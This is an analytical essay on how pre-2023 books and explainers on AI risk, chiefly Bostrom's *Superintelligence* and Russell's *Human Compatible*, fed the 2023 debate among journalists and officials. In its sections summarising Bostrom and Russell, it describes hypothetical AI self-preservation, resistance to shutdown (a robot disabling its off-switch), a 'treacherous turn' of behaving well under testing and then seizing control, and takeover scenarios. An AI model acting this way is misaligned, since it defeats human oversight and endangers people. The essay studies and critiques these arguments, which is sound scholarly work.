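# How books and explainers written before 2023 were used by journalists and officials in the AI risk debate of 2023

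## What happened in 2023, and how to tell that a text was used

The AI risk debate of 2023 was a public argument over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Specialists had argued about this among themselves for years, but in 2023 the argument reached front pages, parliaments and government papers within a few months. Several books had already presented the case to general readers: *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark, *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord and *The Alignment Problem* (2020) by the writer Brian Christian. Explainers, meaning free articles, essay series and videos that introduce a subject to non-specialists, had done the same. Reporters and officials who came to AI risk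 in 2023 could find terms, comparisons, figures and experts in these works, but it is hard to establish how much they took from them.

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded. It asked for a six-month pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A US Senate subcommittee held hearings on AI on 16 May and 25 July. The extinction statement, released on 30 May, was a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In October the British government published a discussion paper on the most advanced AI systems, and on 1 and 2 November it hosted its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

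An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, so a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs also counts. Superintelligence means a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in practically every field. This is in substance Bostrom's definition, and Burden (2023) points out in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that it deliberately leaves open how anyone would build such a machine.

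Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Burden allows for alignment with a single person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so a system could be perfectly aligned with its owner and still endanger everyone else.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or have handed over decisions they cannot take back. Burden describes scenarios for both. In the fast one, a single system quickly becomes superintelligent and seizes power before anyone can intervene. In the slow one, many systems gradually take over policing, logistics and the running of companies. Each pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes, and there is no particular day on which the situation becomes irreversible. People may well survive the slow version, so an article that warns of lost control does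 not necessarily warn of extinction, and counting the two together would overstate the number of extinction warnings.

### Why reporters and officials use prepared material

A reporter who gets the subject at noon and has an article due by six is not going to read *Superintelligence*. Journalists were under this kind of time pressure long before ChatGPT. By 2006 journalists on British national newspapers were producing three times as much copy as twenty years earlier, while their number had hardly changed. In two sample weeks of that year, about 60% of domestic news articles in the British quality papers and the *Daily Mail* came wholly or mainly from press releases and agency copy, as did 34% of broadcast stories.

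Oscar Gandy, an American political economist of communication, described this dependence in economic terms in *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982). He used the term "information subsidy" for material that lowers the cost of producing news. Pooley (2019), in *Oral History of Oscar H. Gandy, Jr*, summarises the idea as organisations with resources shaping coverage by giving journalists ready-to-use material. Newsrooms have to pay someone to find a story, understand it, check it and explain it. If an outsider bears part of that cost, the story becomes cheaper to produce and newsrooms run more stories like it, without anyone having to bribe or persuade an editor.

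Gandy told Pooley that he found the idea in the work of the economist Randall Bartlett, who wrote about power exercised through information. Gandy was concerned less with newspapers themselves than with government decisions and how powerful actors use subsidies to extend their power. In *Toward a Political Economy of Framing*, Gandy (2016) observed that later researchers had applied the concept mainly to the media agenda and individual persuasion, and far less to legislatures, regulators and courts.

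A book about AI risk can serve a reporter in the same way as a press release. Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, because that is its only goal, saves the reporter several paragraphs on why a machine without malice might still be dangerous. A probability of catastrophe provides a number for the headline. The reporter can also call the author, who probably has a university post, for comment.

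That last item may matter more than it seems, because checking a source also takes time. *Source credibility as “information subsidy”*, an article on Mexican human rights organisations, describes how these groups built credibility through relationships with journalists, standing among human rights leaders and membership of networks. This gave journalists a "verification subsidy", meaning they could trust the groups' information sooner. A professor with a well-known book already has much of that credibility. The comparison is only an analogy, since a small organisation in Mexico has to earn trust that an Oxford professor gets more or less automatically, but in both cases the reporter spends less time checking.

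*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models lobbying as a grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour to legislators whom the lobbyist selects. More familiar models treat it as buying votes or changing minds. In the subsidy model, the help can greatly affect what a legislator gets done without changing what the legislator believes. Similarly, a book that already sorts the risks of AI into chapters could make a large difference to a civil servant who has three weeks to write a paper on AI, without changing what the civil servant believes.

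Gandy's concept of a subsidy does not fit books perfectly. He had in mind powerful actors who supply information to influence a decision. Bostrom did not write his 2014 book for the journalists of 2023, and readers have to pay for it. Explainers fit better because they are free, and the pause letter fits better still. Calling a book a "subsidy" means only that it saved someone work, and does not imply that it was part of a campaign.

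### Four kinds of use

The easiest evidence to find is a named citation, in a footnote or in the body of an article, that credits the text or its author for an idea. It shows that the writer used the text, but almost nothing else. The writer may have read only one page, or cited the book in order to disagree with it, or an assistant may have added the reference after the argument was complete. Most importantly, a citation doesn't show that the text persuaded the writer, because people take help from texts they already agree with, as in Hall and Deardorff's model. Evidence of persuasion might be a minister's statement that a book changed her view, or drafts of a policy from before and after its writer read the text. Comparing citation counts across genres can also mislead. Government papers carry footnotes and newspaper articles usually don't, so a higher count in Whitehall may reflect only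 house style.

Uncredited borrowing, the use of a term, comparison or argument without naming where it came from, leaves only a resemblance. To make a case, one has to find something distinctive in the earlier text, find it again in the later one, and rule out nearer sources. The paperclips are distinctive. "AI could wipe us out" is not. Even a good match can't show that the writer opened the book, since an interviewee may have supplied the example over the phone, or the writer may have met it in an explainer. (Nor does it show bad behaviour. Reporters have no duty to footnote a common expression.)

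When a journalist or official used an author as a source, the evidence is the author's name in an article, a witness list or the acknowledgements of an official paper. But the author may have been consulted for reasons other than the book. Russell co-wrote a standard university textbook on AI, so a committee might well have called him even if he had never written *Human Compatible*. Tegmark's institute published the pause letter, which was reason enough to contact him in March 2023. Introducing him as "author of *Life 3.0*" is slightly stronger evidence that the book led to the invitation, though the reporter may only be telling readers who he is. An author may also say things in a hearing that are not in the book.

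Probabilities and survey results repeated from an earlier text should be the easiest borrowings to trace, provided the writer also repeats their conditions. Burden reports a 5% chance of catastrophic risk from AI by 2070, taken from what Burden considers the most rigorous evaluation to date. An article that prints "5% by 2070" points to that evaluation, but one that prints only "5%" could equally be using a 2022 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer to a differently worded question without that date was also 5%. A matching number can show where a writer got it, but not whether the writer knew what it measured or believed it.

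### When the word is older than the book

Suppose an article from April 2023 warns that a machine smarter than any human could design an even smarter one, and so on until machines far surpass people. Bostrom discusses this idea in *Superintelligence*. Did the reporter get it from him?

The argument is about half a century older than the book. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War, set it out in three sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine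 is the "last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

That covers self-improvement, a machine that surpasses its makers and the problem of control, all from talks that Good began giving in 1962. He did not think the idea was his alone, and he remarked that it was curious how seldom people made the point outside science fiction.

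An article on Gizmodo describes the passage as "rarely left out of discussions of artificial intelligence and the Singularity", a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast to comprehend. According to Burden, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge drew heavily on it for a 1993 essay that mentions the physical extinction of the human race. Bostrom reprints it in *Superintelligence*. The reporter of April 2023 could have come across the argument in any of these places, or heard it from someone who had.

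Vocabulary gives some evidence of which text a writer used. A writer who uses Good's word "ultraintelligent" has almost certainly seen his passage, though probably in someone else's book. "Superintelligence" suggests a later source, but not necessarily Bostrom's 2014 book, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, was writing about superintelligent machines well before then.

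A writer's description of Good can also show whether they read the original paper. It opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." A few pages later, Good cites an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggests that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", although "the sign is uncertain". He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but also that it might make humanity redundant. A writer who presents him purely as an early prophet of doom has probably read only the three sentences.

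Good was a Bayesian, somebody who treats reasoning as the updating of probabilities, and his paper insists that every practical inference should take account of both the starting probability and the "weight of evidence". The second of these is what a shared word needs. As a formula:

weight = log [ P(match, if the writer used the book) / P(match, if the writer did not) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten articles that draw on Bostrom mention machines cleverer than people, and so do eight in ten articles that don't. The ratio is 1.1, so such a mention is almost no evidence that an article draws on Bostrom. Now suppose that three in ten articles that draw on Bostrom mention paperclips, against one in a hundred of the others. The ratio is 30, so a mention of paperclips is strong evidence. The common mistake is to notice that the book contains the idea without checking how often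 the idea appears in articles that don't draw on the book. Even with a ratio of 30, the mention is evidence only that the example goes back to Bostrom somehow, perhaps at third hand.

### The rival account

The earlier books and explainers may not have mattered much. On the main rival account, the behaviour of the new systems and the warnings of famous scientists drove the debate in 2023, and reporters added the books afterwards as further reading.

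The timing supports the rival account. *Superintelligence* had been out for eight years when ChatGPT appeared. According to Burden, it had received some press attention and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, but no debate on the scale of 2023 had followed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports an analysis that sorts words in news articles by the kind of situation they evoke, so that "risk", "harm" or "safe" each trigger a frame. The share of danger-related frames rose from 1.76% before ChatGPT's release to 2.19% after it, an increase of about a quarter that is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001). This fits the rival account but does not prove it, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events in those months, including the pause letter.

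In the same analysis, frames that can name a danger without saying who or what is in danger grew more than frames about something being at risk. Unexplained references to "AI risks" also became more common. Wording this vague can't be used to trace influence, because a writer could have taken it from any of the five books or from a colleague.

For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues collected opinion pieces published in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15, politicians 14, non-governmental organisations 10, and people who combined business and academia 4. This small sample from one country gives limited support to the rival account's claim that scientists had the leading role. It is also evidence against the view that the books' concerns simply took over,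 because Bruinsma and colleagues see growing emphasis from 2022 onwards on concrete, present risks, which they distinguish from hypothetical or existential ones.

The two accounts overlap. Bruinsma and colleagues single out Tegmark as a vocal academic whom Swedish media sometimes recruit as an expert, and as the initiator of the pause letter. He is both a famous scientist giving a warning and the author of *Life 3.0*, so counting his appearances for one account or the other would be arbitrary. Evidence about where a scientist's worry came from can separate the accounts. If researchers who changed their minds in 2023 point to what the new systems could do, that favours the rival account. If they point to arguments they had read, or recognisably repeat them, the books had a part in the warnings too.

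It also helps to separate what prompted a story from where its ideas came from. ChatGPT gave newspapers a reason to write about AI, but it is much less obvious that a chatbot which composes essays and gets facts wrong would, by itself, make anyone think of extinction. Cheating at school and lost jobs are more immediate worries. The steps from chatbot to extinction were already set out in the books, but scientists could also work them out for themselves, and fiction has had creations turning on their makers since *Frankenstein*. If an article reaches extinction through a killer robot, the idea probably came from films, but if it describes a machine that resists being switched off because it has a goal to finish, it is using an argument with known authors.

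## 2014 to 2016: Superintelligence and its first press coverage

Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile for *The New Yorker*, reports that *Superintelligence* began as a chapter in a book Bostrom was writing about existential risks in general, which also had chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. The AI chapter kept growing until he pasted it into a separate file. According to the profile, Bostrom did not intend *Superintelligence* as a deeply original work. He took ideas from the margins of academic life and organized them in the manner of analytic philosophy. These included Good's intelligence explosion and the sub-goals that advanced AI systems would tend to have, which Stephen Omohundro had described in two papers in 2008.

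In an interview called *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said he wanted people to take seriously that success in AI would arguably be the most important event in human history and might carry an existential risk. He also wanted to make enough progress on the problem for researchers to see specific projects they could take up. The second aim probably explains why a book that sold to general readers is so dense.

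### From human-level machines to a decisive advantage

Bostrom begins with the routes to superintelligence. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review for the journal *Futures*, lists them: AI, sped-up emulations of human brains, genetic enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, and vast networks of people and machines. Bostrom considers AI the most plausible, because people can copy and edit a digital mind and add to its memory and processing power. Having several routes matters to the argument because an obstacle on one need not block the others.

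Next comes the speed of the transition. Bostrom expresses it as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first human developers supply the effort. At what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system becomes able to do most of the work on itself, and from then on the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, improvement goes from linear to exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the two effects cancel out and improvement stays linear. The speed of improvement therefore depends on how hard further progress is around the human level, which nobody could measure in 2014.

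Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might not be very hard, because a village idiot and a scientific genius have almost identical brains. Researchers might need decades to build an AI that matches a mouse, then a chimp, then the village idiot, but pass the genius almost immediately afterwards. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had suggested that this last stage could take "a matter of days rather than years". He is more cautious in *Superintelligence*, where he allows for a slow transition but thinks a fast or moderate one likely enough to deserve serious attention.

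A fast transition would also affect who ends up in charge. If the final stage takes a week, a project three months ahead of its rivals will have a superintelligence while they still have nothing comparable, but if it takes thirty years, the rivals can catch up. Bostrom calls a lead big enough to let one project get its way worldwide a "decisive strategic advantage".

### Almost any goal, but similar sub-goals

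In chapter 7, Bostrom discusses what such a system would do with its advantage. The British government's discussion paper cited this chapter in a footnote nine years later. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already presented the chapter's two theses, and it gives the reasoning in full.

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. A brilliant agent could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom about which ends are worth having.

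Many readers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is good and then want it. Bostrom mentions David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, which would answer the objection, but he does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might plan very well without ever acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who plans his life sensibly except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Even if this man is irrational, he could still be an excellent planner, which is all the thesis requires.

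The thesis concerns only what is possible. It does not imply that AI systems will have bad goals, or that their makers could easily give them good ones. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, an otherwise careful retrospective, wrongly explains "orthogonal to" as "at variance with", which means conflict rather than independence.

The instrumental convergence thesis makes such agents somewhat more predictable. It holds that some sub-goals help with almost any final goal, so many different agents would have reason to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five such sub-goals.

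- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists next year can work on its goal next year. It need not value its own survival for this to apply.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping its present final goals: if an agent's goal changes, its future self will no longer work for the old one. For software this may matter more than survival, because a program that has copies of itself elsewhere loses little when one copy stops.
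- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning generally leads to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology gets more of whatever the agent values out of the same materials.
- Resource acquisition: matter and energy are useful for nearly everything, including defences and backup copies.

Bostrom gives exceptions to most of these. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises, or do without extra knowledge because it has good advisers. He also admits that competition between several superintelligences would complicate the analysis in ways nobody fully understood.

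Giving the agent a modest goal does not obviously help. Suppose it has to make exactly 32 paperclips, and after making them it is, say, 99.9% sure that it counted correctly. Another check might raise that to 99.99%. Further checks would add less and less certainty, but always some, so if checking sacrifices nothing the agent cares about, the agent has a reason to keep gathering resources for more checks.

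Bostrom combines the two theses to explain the danger. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi has no grudge against people. But people might switch it off, and they are made of matter it could use, so it has a reason to get rid of them if it expects to calculate more decimals without them.

### Good behaviour and plain instructions

Bostrom argues that an AI could behave well in testing and still be dangerous after its release. He calls this the "treacherous turn" and illustrates it with a story, in a passage of the book that a university website reproduces as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In the story, driverless cars and military drones make fatal mistakes, and engineers find that smarter software makes fewer of them. After years of this, everyone believes that a smarter AI is a safer AI. A team then builds a general AI and tests it in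 a closed environment, where it behaves very well, so they let it out. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it begins to reshape the world according to its own goal.

A weak system has every reason to cooperate, whether its goal is harmful or good. Favourable test results are about equally probable either way, so they carry almost no "weight of evidence", the term Good used in 1965. This is also awkward for the argument, because no record of good behaviour could count against it.

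The machine may behave well at first without deceiving anyone. In Bostrom's example, its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do that only by giving helpful answers and earning money, so it does both. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better.

*Superintelligence* calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", in which the machine achieves its stated goal in a way its makers would hate. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI told to keep people safe and happy might put everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* repeated another example, in which a machine might obey a rule against harming humans by preventing any from being born. Makers can add rules only against outcomes they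 have thought of, and a superintelligence would think of more than they could.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university handout that maps the argument, separates two parts. In the first, superintelligence this century is a serious possibility, because there are several routes to it and because intelligent systems can help to improve themselves. The second part has three premises:

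1. A superintelligence could bring all the resources on Earth, people included, under its control.
2. Its intelligence does not settle what its final goals are.
3. Whatever those goals are, it is likely to want as many physical resources as possible.

The handout concludes from these premises that the end of human civilisation is a "plausible default outcome". Without the first premise, the machine would want the world's resources but couldn't get them. Without the second, it might become benevolent as it became more intelligent. Without the third, the pi machine could calculate without seeking the world's resources. Bostrom is describing what might happen by default, if nobody solves the problem of control, and much of the book is about solving it.

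The specialists whom Brundage cites mostly disputed the speed of the transition rather than orthogonality. The economist Robin Hanson thought intelligence was a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many good mental modules. He therefore saw "no one place to improve it" and couldn't see how one project would improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Khatchadourian he was unsure whether intelligence worked this way. He thought human-level AI was far away if the brain is a million separate evolved tricks, but might not be if it is about twenty-three general mechanisms that work well together. He no longer felt, as he had twenty-five years earlier, that there were gaping holes.

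Bostrom can accept that intelligence has many components, because his definition requires only an agent that is good at reaching its goals. But an intelligence explosion requires progress on some components to speed up progress on the rest, and Hanson's objection weakens the case that it would.

The other two critics each questioned one half of Bostrom's ratio. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, used technology funding as a stand-in for effort and found surprisingly little evidence that more of it leads to faster progress. If effort makes so little difference, the crossover point matters much less, though money is a poor stand-in for a machine that can work on its own design day and night. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, suspected that recalcitrance might rise steeply. Growing complexity could stall AI research, and human brains may face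 the same limit, which might explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. But he called all of this guesswork, and Bostrom was claiming only a serious possibility.

These objections weaken the argument more than its defenders sometimes acknowledged. If no single project pulls far ahead, the first premise has much less support, and several systems of similar strength might keep one another in check. Brundage replied that the book would still be useful for designing less powerful systems. That is a fair point about the book's usefulness, but making it means giving up a good part of the book's warning.

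Another objection was that the scenario assumes an agent with one fixed goal, which no person has. Bostrom had conceded in 2003 that humans might not have a top goal at all, but he had also recommended building a superintelligence with one. He thought a fixed goal would make a friendly machine reliable, even though it makes a paperclip machine dangerous, because an agent whose top goal is friendliness has no reason to change it, just as a true friend wants to remain your friend.

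Bostrom was less convincing about systems that are not agents. Khatchadourian records him considering an "oracle" that only answers yes or no, and remarking that even this might contain agent-like processes. That may be true, and it is a reason for caution about oracles, but it hardly shows that every powerful AI system must have a final goal.

The most common complaint was about timing. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early". Stuart Russell replied with a story. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford declared that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, irritated by the remark in the next day's newspaper, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that eminent scientists can misjudge how far away a technology is, but not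 how often they do. Bostrom's argument does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, because if making it safe takes longer than building it, work on safety has to begin while it still looks distant.

### The paperclips

The paperclip example first appeared in two short passages of Bostrom's 2003 paper, eleven years before the book. The first is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence might have no wish to rebel and want only to serve humanity. It might equally have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, he writes that if well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, they could produce a machine that turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

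He needed a goal that was obviously pointless and harmless. The entry *paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips work well because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they stir little emotion. If the machine were trying to cure cancer or win a war, readers would argue about whether the goal justified the harm, which they wouldn't do over paperclips.

The paperclip example is not a forecast about paperclip factories, so the objection that no company would give an AI such a goal misses its purpose. It gives no probability of catastrophe. Readers also have to accept from the start that a machine of such power can exist, because the example gives no reason to think so. The story leaves out the premises about speed and power, which critics disputed most.

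The paper that introduced the paperclip example did not call for a stop, either. Bostrom expected that advanced nanotechnology might threaten humanity's survival and that a superintelligence could protect people from it, so he concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Anyone who uses the example to argue for a pause is therefore making a different argument from the one Bostrom made in that paper.

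By September 2014, Chen (2014) was already using the paperclip example in the opening paragraph of *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article for *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. Chen suggests that the world may end because of a superintelligence that "just wants more paper clips". The machine first collects paperclips, then realises that it would get more if it were smarter and improves its own algorithm. Later it buys them, steals them and perhaps turns the Earth into a factory. The paragraph covers orthogonality and two of the five convergent sub-goals without using any technical terms.

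She mistakenly reports that the danger comes from an agent that "lacks common sense", an error that later writers often repeated. Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom and social skills, so the machine could understand that nobody wanted this many paperclips. It would keep making them because its goal is to make paperclips, not to please its makers. A reader who misses this will think the problem disappears once AI systems are clever enough to understand what people mean.

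The details of a retelling can also help to trace its source. Bostrom's 2003 paper does not say what the machine's job is, but in his 2014 book it manages production in a factory. A reporter who puts the machine in a factory is therefore probably drawing on the book, or on someone who had read it. Ough (2025) mixes the two versions in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, which starts with a system that has to improve the output of a paperclip factory and then quotes the ending from the 2003 paper.

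### Praise, ridicule and headlines

*Superintelligence* ranked seventeenth on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August 2014. That month Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended it, and told an audience in China that he could not understand how people failed to see what a huge challenge AI posed. Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, praised it in a 2015 blog post. Admirers compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit also thought it important, though Parfit had a personal connection to Bostrom, who, according to Ough, had once lodged in his house.

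Reviewers were divided. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* called the book thoughtful, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Machine Smart* admired Bostrom's erudition. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* was more critical of one of his proposed solutions, which is to have the AI pursue the values people would choose for it if they were as intelligent as it is. People would have to take the machine's word that it had worked those values out correctly, and the reviewer thought some readers would consider this cheating.

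The harshest comments came from people who worked in computing. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", though he conceded that the field would one day have to face questions about superintelligence. Another prominent researcher was no more worried about the prospect than about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier of Microsoft refused to call it a debate, because he thought people were expressing religious feelings in technical language. Lanier was offering a theory about why people believe the argument, and did not address any of its premises.

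Some researchers were becoming more interested in AI risk, but probably not only because of the book. In January 2015 Max Tegmark brought AI researchers and people who worked on AI risk together in Puerto Rico, and many of the researchers signed an open letter asking for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Musk gave $10 million for such research, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre under Bostrom. Meanwhile, deep learning was solving problems that experts had expected to last for decades. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years before they could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions. Russell told Khatchadourian that almost all of his contemporaries were seeing progress they had not expected. These events give some support, as early as 2015, to the rival explanation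 that new systems and famous scientists did more than the books to shape the 2023 debate.

Officials had also begun to listen to Bostrom. He briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015, and Khatchadourian reported that he travelled almost every month, including to Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington.

Newspapers and magazines mostly presented the subject as a choice between doom and no doom. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* was an interview with Bostrom, published the same month as Musk's tweet. *Slate* ran an extract on how intelligence relates to goals, one of the book's drier subjects, under the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, links to the extract and introduces Bostrom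 as someone with detailed arguments for fearing Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Bostrom's 2012 paper, however, had begun with a warning against imagining machines with human passions.

Brundage complained in 2015 that the media often misdescribed the ideas of Bostrom and his endorsers. His two examples were a 2014 article on the technology site Gigaom about why Musk was "right and wrong about AI" and a January 2015 *Business Insider* article that gave seven reasons why Musk was wrong to believe that intelligent robots would one day kill everyone. Articles like these pointed to the limits of existing AI as if that settled the matter. Brundage answered that Bostrom allowed that superintelligence might be decades away and thought the safety problem hard enough to need all of that time.

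Brundage gave only two articles as examples and did not count press coverage. He also admired the book, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, put his review on its website. Both articles' headlines are about Elon Musk, though Brundage did not remark on this. They suggest that many people who argued about the ideas in *Superintelligence* in those months were responding to a tweet by Musk, so a press search for Bostrom's name would miss some of the book's effect and some of the confusion about it.

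### What was short enough to repeat

A reporter could use several pieces of the book without explaining the rest. Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. In interviews he mentioned gorillas, whose survival now depends on humans, a cleverer species, and genies, who grant a careless wish exactly as it was worded. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg so they can raise a helper, and who put off the question of how to tame an owl until they have one. Khatchadourian used all four. The reviewer for Pacific Standard picked out the paperclips and the electrodes, and The Week mentioned electrodes in people's facial muscles to keep everyone smiling.

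These images support different claims. The gorillas show what can happen to a species when a more intelligent one appears, but they give no reason why a machine would have harmful goals. The bomb conveys only urgency, and the sparrows only that one should work on controlling something before creating it. The genie explains how instructions go wrong, but it is so old that a journalist who used it in 2023 might never have heard of Bostrom. Of the images that fit into two sentences, the paperclips come closest to an argument.

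The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance and the link between a fast transition and a decisive advantage were much harder to repeat, because each takes a page to explain and has no simple image. The treacherous turn has a memorable name, but explaining it takes a story with several stages. Bostrom's doubts were short enough to repeat but made poor headlines. He wrote that many of the points in the book were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones. In early 2015, Tim Urban published two long illustrated essays on superintelligence on his website, which gave readers who found the book too heavy a free alternative.

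## 2017 to 2020: Life 3.0, Human Compatible, The Precipice and The Alignment Problem

Four more books about the dangers of AI reached general readers between 2017 and 2020, all of them easier to read than *Superintelligence*. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark sorts life into three stages. Evolution fixes the bodies and behaviour of simple organisms (Life 1.0), people can change their behaviour by learning (Life 2.0), and an advanced AI could also redesign its hardware (Life 3.0). Like Bostrom, Tegmark thinks an AI could be dangerous without malice or consciousness if its goals differ from people's. The book's most quotable part is its list of twelve possible futures. In one, a superintelligence keeps a few people alive like zoo animals, and in another, people keep a superintelligence locked up and live off its inventions. Elon Musk recommended the book, and Barack Obama named it among his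 favourites of 2018. But reporters already had reason to call Tegmark because of his institute and the Puerto Rico meeting.

### Human Compatible: the trouble with fixed objectives

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, one of the best-known AI researchers, criticizes how his field defines progress. Under what he calls the standard model, people give a machine an objective, the machine looks for the best way to achieve it, and researchers count it as progress when machines get better at this. Russell thinks this is a mistake because people can't write down everything they care about, and a machine with an incomplete objective may do more damage the better it gets at pursuing it.

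Bostrom had made much the same point about hypothetical machines, but Russell applied it to software people already used, such as the algorithms that choose what users see on social media. The New Statesman (2021) cites his account, in which designers expected these algorithms to get more clicks by showing people more of what they already liked, but the algorithms instead learned to change users so that their clicks became easier to predict. Users with more extreme preferences, he said, "seemed to be more predictable". Russell was proposing a mechanism, and the quoted passage gives no figure for how many people's views it changed. Still, a reporter could use the example without asking readers to imagine a superintelligence.

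Russell illustrates the general point with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food. The lesson is the same as that of Bostrom's genie, and later uses of the story are just as hard to trace to a particular book. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) cites *Human Compatible* several times but tells the Midas story in a footnote without crediting Russell, which wasn't necessary because the story is thousands of years old.

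Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy once machines are much more intelligent than they are. Bostrom had used gorillas too, but Russell adds that the gorillas' own ancestors accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. An article in which gorillas simply lose out to a cleverer species could therefore draw on either of them, but the question of whether the gorillas were wise to create humans probably comes from Russell.

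The book also includes a robot that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, struggled to see any intelligence in such a machine. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued in the *New York Times* that general intelligence can't exist without common sense and social values. The disagreement is partly about the word "intelligent", since a machine might be good enough at chemistry and planning to do the damage without deserving to be called that. But Mitchell also made a factual claim, that nobody can build general competence without common sense, and a thought experiment can't settle that.

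### "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"

Some people argued that no machine would resist shutdown unless somebody had programmed it to protect itself. Russell answered that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, traces the line to an article he published in *Scientific American* in 2016, three years before *Human Compatible*. The line explains in eight words why staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, a point that had taken Omohundro and Bostrom pages. On slides for a talk in September 2020, Russell went further and had a coffee-fetching robot disable its off-switch and then Taser all the other customers in Starbucks.

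The coffee line establishes only a motive for avoiding shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024 about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. The paper explains that, under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. This does not settle whether shutdown would be catastrophically difficult, since a coffee robot may have no means of stopping anyone.

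Russell's remedy consists of three principles.

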